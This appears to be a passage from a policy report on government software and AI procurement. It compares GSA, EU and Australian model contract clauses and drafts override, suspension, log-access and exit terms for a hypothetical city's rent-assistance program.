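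More than a year later, the city was still paying PEU millions a day, The Citizen reported. Before it could stop, it had to replace the meters of about 12,800 customers, mostly large electricity users. A court-approved settlement allowed four months for the transition, which the city was supposed to start by giving PEU a date. At R5 million a day, even a prompt four-month transition would have cost about R600 million. The judges could void the contract, but ending the payments depended on the city, and each month it put off giving notice added about R150 million.

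Johannesburg's City Power has far more customers to protect during a handover. About 293,000 of its 396,461 customers (74%) were on prepaid electricity in mid-2025. If the system that sells them electricity stopped during a contract dispute, many could be without power within days. In October 2026 the utility advertised a tender for outside companies to sell prepaid electricity and monitor purchases. The winners must connect their technology to City Power's existing systems, according to *City Power’s electricity theft crackdown faces data problem* (Mawson, 2026).

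That requirement could make suppliers easier to replace, but only if City Power controls what a replacement would need. A prepaid meter accepts only codes produced with the right encryption key, so a new seller without the keys could not sell electricity, even with a complete customer list. The company holding the keys may also change during a long contract. Itron won Johannesburg's smart-meter contract in 2012, and its South African business became a separate company, Ontec, in 2016, according to a company profile of Ontec (2019). A duty to hand over the keys should bind any company that takes over the supplier's business, and the utility should test its own copy of the keys while the old supplier is still running the system.

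## Contract clauses that keep control with the public

Johannesburg's City Power can demand its encryption keys only if the signed contract requires the supplier to hand them over. Few cities have lawyers who regularly draft such terms, so several governments have published model clauses for others to copy. The main ones come from the US and Australian governments, the European Union and a coalition of American public agencies. They differ in which software they cover and whether their use is mandatory.

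### Four sets of model terms

Only the US federal clause is mandatory. The General Services Administration (GSA) published clause 552.239-7001 in memo RGO-2026-01. Since October 19, 2026, GSA contracting officers have had to include it in new contracts for AI, and they may add it to existing ones. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalog of pre-negotiated contracts, on November 6, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause is a *class deviation*, a departure from the agency's own regulations. It remains policy until GSA rescinds it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking, according to the FedScoop reporter Will.

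GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". The final clause covers only products in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. It would apply to a federal chatbot that answers questions about disability benefits, but not to Michigan's fraud program, a license plate camera or Marlow's rent-assistance score, unless the vendor had built a language model into the product. The clause governs federal purchases, so cities have to negotiate their own terms.

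The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) cover much more software but are not binding. According to the document, it is a work in progress and does not reflect an official position. A shorter version exists for lower-risk AI. Buyers can also apply the high-risk clauses to algorithms that do not count as AI under the EU's AI Act, so a European city could use them for a program like Michigan's, which the act may not cover.

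Australia published the second version of its model clauses in March 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Australia's Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement*, and later wrote a full contract template based on them. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* notes that the clauses are optional. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)* contains one set of AI terms for off-the-shelf products and another for products that the vendor builds or configures for the agency. The buyer picks one and deletes the other.

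The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José founded in November 2023, had more than 850 member agencies by August 2025. It offers a Vendor Agreement, which it calls a "legal addendum for AI systems", and an AI FactSheet for vendors to fill in. Neither is legally binding until an agency puts it into a contract. The coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* asks vendors to describe every configuration option and its default setting. Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet* also asks how often the vendor updates its models and whether a customer may keep using the current version. A complete answer to the question about defaults would have helped police in Mountain View.

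A FactSheet answer describes the product but may not oblige the vendor to keep it that way. Vendors would probably answer even more vaguely if every sentence could lead to a lawsuit, but Marlow could use the contract to make binding only the two or three answers it relies on, such as the one about default sharing settings.

### What the model terms let a buyer do

The federal, European and Australian texts deal with many of the same powers.

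| Power | GSA clause | EU high-risk clauses | Australian template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case override | None reported | Staff must be able to disregard, override or reverse any result | The vendor gives staff the information they need to override (optional for off-the-shelf products) |
| Changes to the system | Notice within seven days of some harmful changes | The vendor reassesses the system after a substantial change | The buyer approves a change that takes the underlying model outside the specification |
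| Emergency stop | The government may suspend use "at any time" | A stop button or similar procedure | A "circuit-breaker" the buyer can operate |
| Checking | The government may run automated tests | Logs and a yearly audit | Access to the logs at all times |
| Terms on the vendor's website | The clause overrides them | No rule | They have no effect, even if an employee clicks "I agree" |

GSA's suspension right became broader during drafting. The June draft allowed a suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", but the final clause has no such limit, so an agency can suspend first and investigate afterward. Neither Will nor Wiley reports any requirement for a fallback.

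The requirement to give notice of changes is much weaker. A GSA vendor has seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the output less accurate. If a faulty update wrongly closed 200 benefit cases a day, as in Marlow's example, it could close 1,400 before the notice was due. The vendor also has to recognize that its update made the product worse, and it would probably not have released the update if it had known this beforehand.

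The final version of GSA's clause requires vendors to pass it on (lawyers call this *flow-down*) only to subcontractors that handle government data. The chip maker Nvidia had asked for a rule like this, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The limit is sensible for a clause about protecting data, but it would be less useful to Idaho, where a publisher kept the assessment manual secret. A publisher that only licenses a questionnaire may never handle the state's data, so Marlow would need a flow-down that also covers anyone who supplies the rules for a decision.

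The EU clauses are strongest on audits. The buyer can inspect the vendor's compliance once a year, and again after a substantial change, and may publish the conclusions. The buyer pays for the auditor and normally pays the vendor a reasonable fee for cooperating, but owes the vendor nothing if the audit finds a breach. If the two sides disagree about the fee, the vendor still has to do its work.

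Their main weakness is the definition of a substantial change. It excludes changes that the vendor planned for when it first assessed the system, so a vendor that planned monthly threshold updates from the start may not have to reassess anything. The vendor also carries out the assessment. The indemnity covers intellectual property and data protection claims, so it probably wouldn't cover a tenant's claim over a wrongly frozen payment.

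The European Commission published the clauses with a commentary. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticizes the commentary for giving little help in fitting the clauses into a full contract. For example, the clauses require a stop button but do not settle whether the city keeps paying after an official presses it. A minimum-payment term elsewhere in the contract could make the button too expensive to use.

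Australia's circuit-breaker is the best emergency stop of the three because the buyer can either order the vendor to stop the system or stop it directly. The vendor must also stop an off-the-shelf system without waiting for an order if it learns of a dangerous fault. Under the terms for custom systems, the vendor must contact the buyer first if stopping the system would do irreversible harm beyond that of leaving it on. This useful exception should also cover off-the-shelf systems, since they too may be approving 1,500 applications a day.

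The template has a drafting mistake that a buyer should fix. In the off-the-shelf terms, the buyer's power to refuse a new model refers to requests made under clause 44.3, which is among the clauses the buyer is supposed to delete. A court would probably work out what the parties meant, but a city should not have to go to court over a clause number. Even with the correct number, the only remedy attached to a refusal is the right to end the contract. A buyer that depends on the system might accept the new model to avoid losing it.

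For custom systems, the template also does more for affected people than the federal clause appears to. The vendor must explain the logic behind an individual result, and the buyer may share that explanation with the person or use it in court. The drafting notes suggest asking which facts would have to change for the result to be different.

### A clause set for Marlow

Marlow could adopt nine clauses that combine the best parts of these texts and fill their gaps. The deadlines below suit a program that freezes rent payments, and a bus-routing contract would need different ones.

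| Clause | Who holds the power | When it applies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration approval | Benefits director | The vendor wants to change anything that affects decisions or who sees data | 15 business days' notice |
| Case override | Any trained caseworker | She disagrees with a result | The program obeys at once and pauses collection |
| Suspension and fallback | Benefits director or deputy | At any time, for any reason | The program stops within an hour |
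| Remote-access control | City's IT chief | The vendor wants to connect or install an update | The connection closes after each session |
| Log and test access | City auditor, with each claimant entitled to their own file | Always | A nightly copy for the city, and five days for a claimant's file |
| Liability | City attorney | The vendor's breach causes a loss | Payment within 60 days of a ruling or agreement |
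| Exit | Council | The contract expires or the city ends it | 90 days' help, or an extension of up to a year at the old price |
| Publication | City clerk | The city signs, changes or audits the contract | 30 days |
| Council approval of changed uses | Council | An agency wants a new use, new data or access to scores | Before the use begins |

A power is useful only if its holder can afford to use it and can prove that its conditions apply, so the contract also has to settle the following points.

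| Clause | Evidence required | Who pays | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration approval | Results from running old claims through both versions | The vendor, up to a yearly allowance of hours | The vendor restores the old setting and pays to correct the decisions |
| Case override | A short written reason | Included in the fee | The vendor undoes anything the program did after the override |
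| Suspension and fallback | None to stop, but a successful test to restart | The city pays normal fees unless the vendor caused the problem | The city uses its own switch and withholds the fee |
| Remote-access control | A record of each session | The city | The city disconnects the vendor |
| Log and test access | None | Included in the fee, except for an outside auditor | The city withholds 10% of the fee until the records arrive |
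| Liability | A list of affected claims | The vendor, up to $2 million | The city claims on the vendor's insurance |
| Exit | A successful trial export in the first year | The vendor, at a price the contract fixes | The city keeps the final payment |
| Publication | None | The city | The city releases its own copy |
| Council approval of changed uses | A description of the use and its risks | The agency that wants it | The vendor blocks access |

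The extension at the old price comes from the Australian template, which also bans automatic renewal. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026), which advises governments on purchasing, recommends a short first term and a right to end the contract on 60 to 90 days' notice. These terms protect well against lock-in, but Marlow would still need the suspension clause to cover the notice period.

Under the last clause, if the police ask for the rent-assistance scores, the vendor must refuse until it receives a copy of the council's vote. This makes it harder for the benefits director to grant access quietly.

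If Marlow can get only three of the nine clauses, it should insist on configuration approval, suspension, and log and test access. Log and test access lets the city find a fault, suspension lets it stop one, and configuration approval lets it prevent one. Case overrides matter just as much to a person whose rent money has stopped, but they depend more on the city's own rules about training, time and approval.

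A lawyer would have to adapt the wording to local law, but the first clause could be as short as this:

> The Vendor shall not change any rule, threshold, default or sharing setting that could affect a decision about a person, or who can see that person's data, until the Benefits Director approves the change in writing. The Vendor shall describe the change and provide a test version at least 15 business days in advance. Silence is not approval. If the Vendor makes a change without approval, it shall restore the earlier setting within one business day, list every affected decision and pay the City's cost of correcting them.

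The clause does not mention AI, so it also covers ordinary settings. The director can approve a change early. If an update would prevent ten wrongful freezes a day, waiting the full 15 business days would allow about 210, since the program also runs on weekends. Security fixes that affect neither decisions nor access to data need no approval.

The suspension clause has to cover the restart as well:

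> The Benefits Director or a deputy may suspend any part of the System at any time, using the City's own control or by telling the Vendor. The Vendor shall stop that part within one hour and shall not restart it without the Director's written consent. A suspension does not breach or end this contract. The City owes its normal fees during a suspension, but owes nothing if a fault in the System caused it. The City shall test a repaired version within 20 business days of receiving it.

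The words "any part" let the director stop the closures while the program continues to approve applications. During a suspension, the city pays the vendor at most the normal fee, whereas the $40,000 daily charge could make officials afraid to use their right to suspend.

Under the third clause, the city would not have to ask for evidence one case at a time:

> Each night the Vendor shall send the City a complete decision log in a documented format. For each decision, the log shall include the facts used, the version of the rules, the result, the main reasons, any override and the names of everyone who opened the file. The City, or a reviewer who agrees to protect the Vendor's secrets, may test the current version and any version used in the past three years at no extra charge. The City may give people the records of their own cases and use those records in any hearing.

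A vendor might object to storing three years of old versions, especially if it updates the program every month. Marlow could accept a shorter period if it matched the deadline for appeals. The Australian template leaves both the number of versions and the storage period blank.

### Trying the clauses on past disputes

One dispute from each part of the buying process gives a rough test of the nine clauses.

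| Dispute | What would have helped | What would not | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| City employees using ChatGPT in Fresno | None of the nine | All nine | Employees began using it before the city had a contract |
| Chicago's parking meters | A low fixed charge for using city powers | Configuration approval | The city already had the power but had to pay to use it |
| License plate searches in Mountain View | Configuration approval and logs | Case override | The problem was a setting, and nobody had logs to explain it |
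| Michigan's fraud findings | Case override that paused collection | Configuration approval | The agency had approved the bad rules itself |
| Louisville's school buses | A tested fallback | A right to suspend | The district could drop the routes but had no others to run |
| The Pentagon and Anthropic | Help with moving to another supplier | Configuration approval | The two sides disagreed about the terms themselves |
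| Idaho's care budgets | Test access and a right to share the manual | An audit right against the contractor alone | The manual's publisher had no contract with the state |
| Indiana's welfare contract with IBM | Accuracy targets from the first county onward | A higher liability cap alone | The state could not cite a missed accuracy target |
| ShotSpotter in Chicago | An extension at the old price | Council approval of changed uses | The use had not changed, and the dispute was over renewal |

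In four of the nine disputes (the parking meters, Mountain View, Michigan and Louisville), the public body already had the legal power to change or stop what was happening but lacked something else, such as knowledge of a setting or a second set of bus routes. The evidence and cost of each clause therefore deserve as much attention as who holds the power.

The clauses in this table would probably have worked less well in practice than they appear to here. It is easy to write the right clause after a dispute, but officials might not have used it at the time. Michigan's unemployment agency rejected its own adviser's recommendation that an examiner review each fraud finding, so it might have deleted an override clause too.

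The table omits remote-access control, which would not have freed the Polish trains because the conditions that reportedly blocked them were already in their software. A clause requiring the manufacturer to disclose every automatic lock and supply a way to release it would have helped the railway more.

### Can a city get these terms?

A vendor with 50 larger customers may refuse to rewrite its contract for a city like Marlow, partly because of the cost. Suppose a nightly log export costs $60,000 to build. The vendor has to recover the full amount from Marlow if no other customer wants the export, but only $1,200 from each customer if all 50 ask for it. Small cities therefore have a good reason to use shared model terms, even when their own lawyers could write slightly better ones.

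Marlow can protect itself without a vendor's permission by routing payments through its own system, rehearsing its fallback and keeping its old forms. Everett's contract with Govstream shows that a city can get the right to have AI features stopped immediately, but one contract does not show how often vendors agree to this.

The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. Marlow should decide before the tender which terms it can give up. It could accept a lower liability cap or a later publication deadline, but it should reject any vendor that will not let the city stop a program that freezes rent payments.

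Cooperative purchasing makes negotiation harder because another government has already agreed to the main terms. But a participating addendum can add protections, as Iowa's did with Unisys. An Iowa county could also add configuration approval in its own order if Unisys agreed. Everyone would have less work if the lead state included the clauses in its original tender. GovAI Coalition members had submitted more than 100 cooperative contracts by August 2025, so one well-drafted contract could help many other agencies.

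GSA's drafting of its AI clause partly tested the objection that strict terms drive bidders away. Palantir asked the agency to withdraw the rule altogether (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). In August, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The contractors' association PSC (2026) called the flow-down duties unworkable for companies that release their models openly, and asked for a phased timeline and lighter compliance work.

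PSC's point about open models is a good one, because a company that posts a model for anyone to download may never have dealt with the contractor that uses it, and the contractor has no obvious way to make it sign anything. GSA narrowed the flow-down rules and exempted fully open models from some of the requirements on foreign control, but it did not extend that exemption to models released only as *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. It broadened its right to suspend at the same time. This suggests that a buyer can meet practical objections without giving up an emergency stop, at least if it buys as much as the federal government does.

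These comments do not show how many companies would leave, although the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) notes that the coalition's members make a significant share of the sales under GSA contracts. Better evidence should soon be available, because GSA could publish how many suppliers decline the new terms and how much prices change for those who stay. Marlow could get similar evidence by asking bidders for prices with and without each of its three main clauses.

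A city can notice wrong results without an expert, which answers another objection, that cities will never use their audit rights because they lack the staff. An annual audit of the European kind does need an outside expert, and a fault that begins the day after one audit could last a year before the next. But if a caseworker in Marlow takes ten minutes to check a claim in the nightly log, she can check 600 claims in 100 hours, or two and a half weeks. A random sample of that size would probably catch an error that affects one claim in 200. She may not be able to explain the error, but she can tell the director to suspend that part of the program and make the vendor explain it.

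There is little evidence that governments enforce AI clauses. GSA's clause has been mandatory for less than two months, and Kuehnert and colleagues studied what vendors disclosed, not whether cities held vendors to those disclosures. If cities often buy from vendors that fail their standards, as Johnson and colleagues heard, enforcement will probably be weak too. Governments have enforced older contract terms, but not always quickly. Cambridge terminated its contract soon after Flock installed cameras without permission, while Indiana spent nine years in court before it collected from IBM. A city is more likely to use a remedy that needs no lawsuit, such as withholding 10% of the next payment.

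### Why the council also needs to legislate

Even a well-enforced contract gives rights to the government that signed it, and that government might not use them for the public's benefit. GSA's clause lets agencies test a model for any factor the government chooses, including "unsolicited ideological content." Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. She worried that officials could label content they disliked "ideological" and refuse to work with the vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought the final clause still left room for political pressure, though less than the earlier drafts did.

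Marlow's suspension clause carries a similar risk. A director could use it to switch off a program that kept finding errors in the director's own department. Requiring evidence before every suspension would reduce this risk but make suspension too slow in an emergency. Marlow could instead require the director to publish a reason within two days and get the council's consent for any suspension longer than 30 days.

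Contracts also leave out the people the software affects. Marlow's tenants usually can't enforce the city's contract, and the director and vendor can amend it without asking them. An ordinance could give tenants the right to see their own records and to have a person review a frozen payment, whichever vendor the city used. It could also require the three main clauses in every contract for software that affects someone's benefits, freedom or home.

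The council would still need contracts to make such an ordinance work. A law can require the city to keep records, but the contract has to specify their file format and the hour the vendor sends them. An ordinance also cannot force a company to bid, so before passing one, the council should ask vendors which duties they could meet.

The council could make departments follow the ordinance by forbidding the city treasurer to pay for software whose contract lacks the required clauses. This would also cover card purchases. It would not stop an employee from pasting a tenant's file into a free chatbot, so the city would also have to block unapproved tools on its computers and give employees an approved one.
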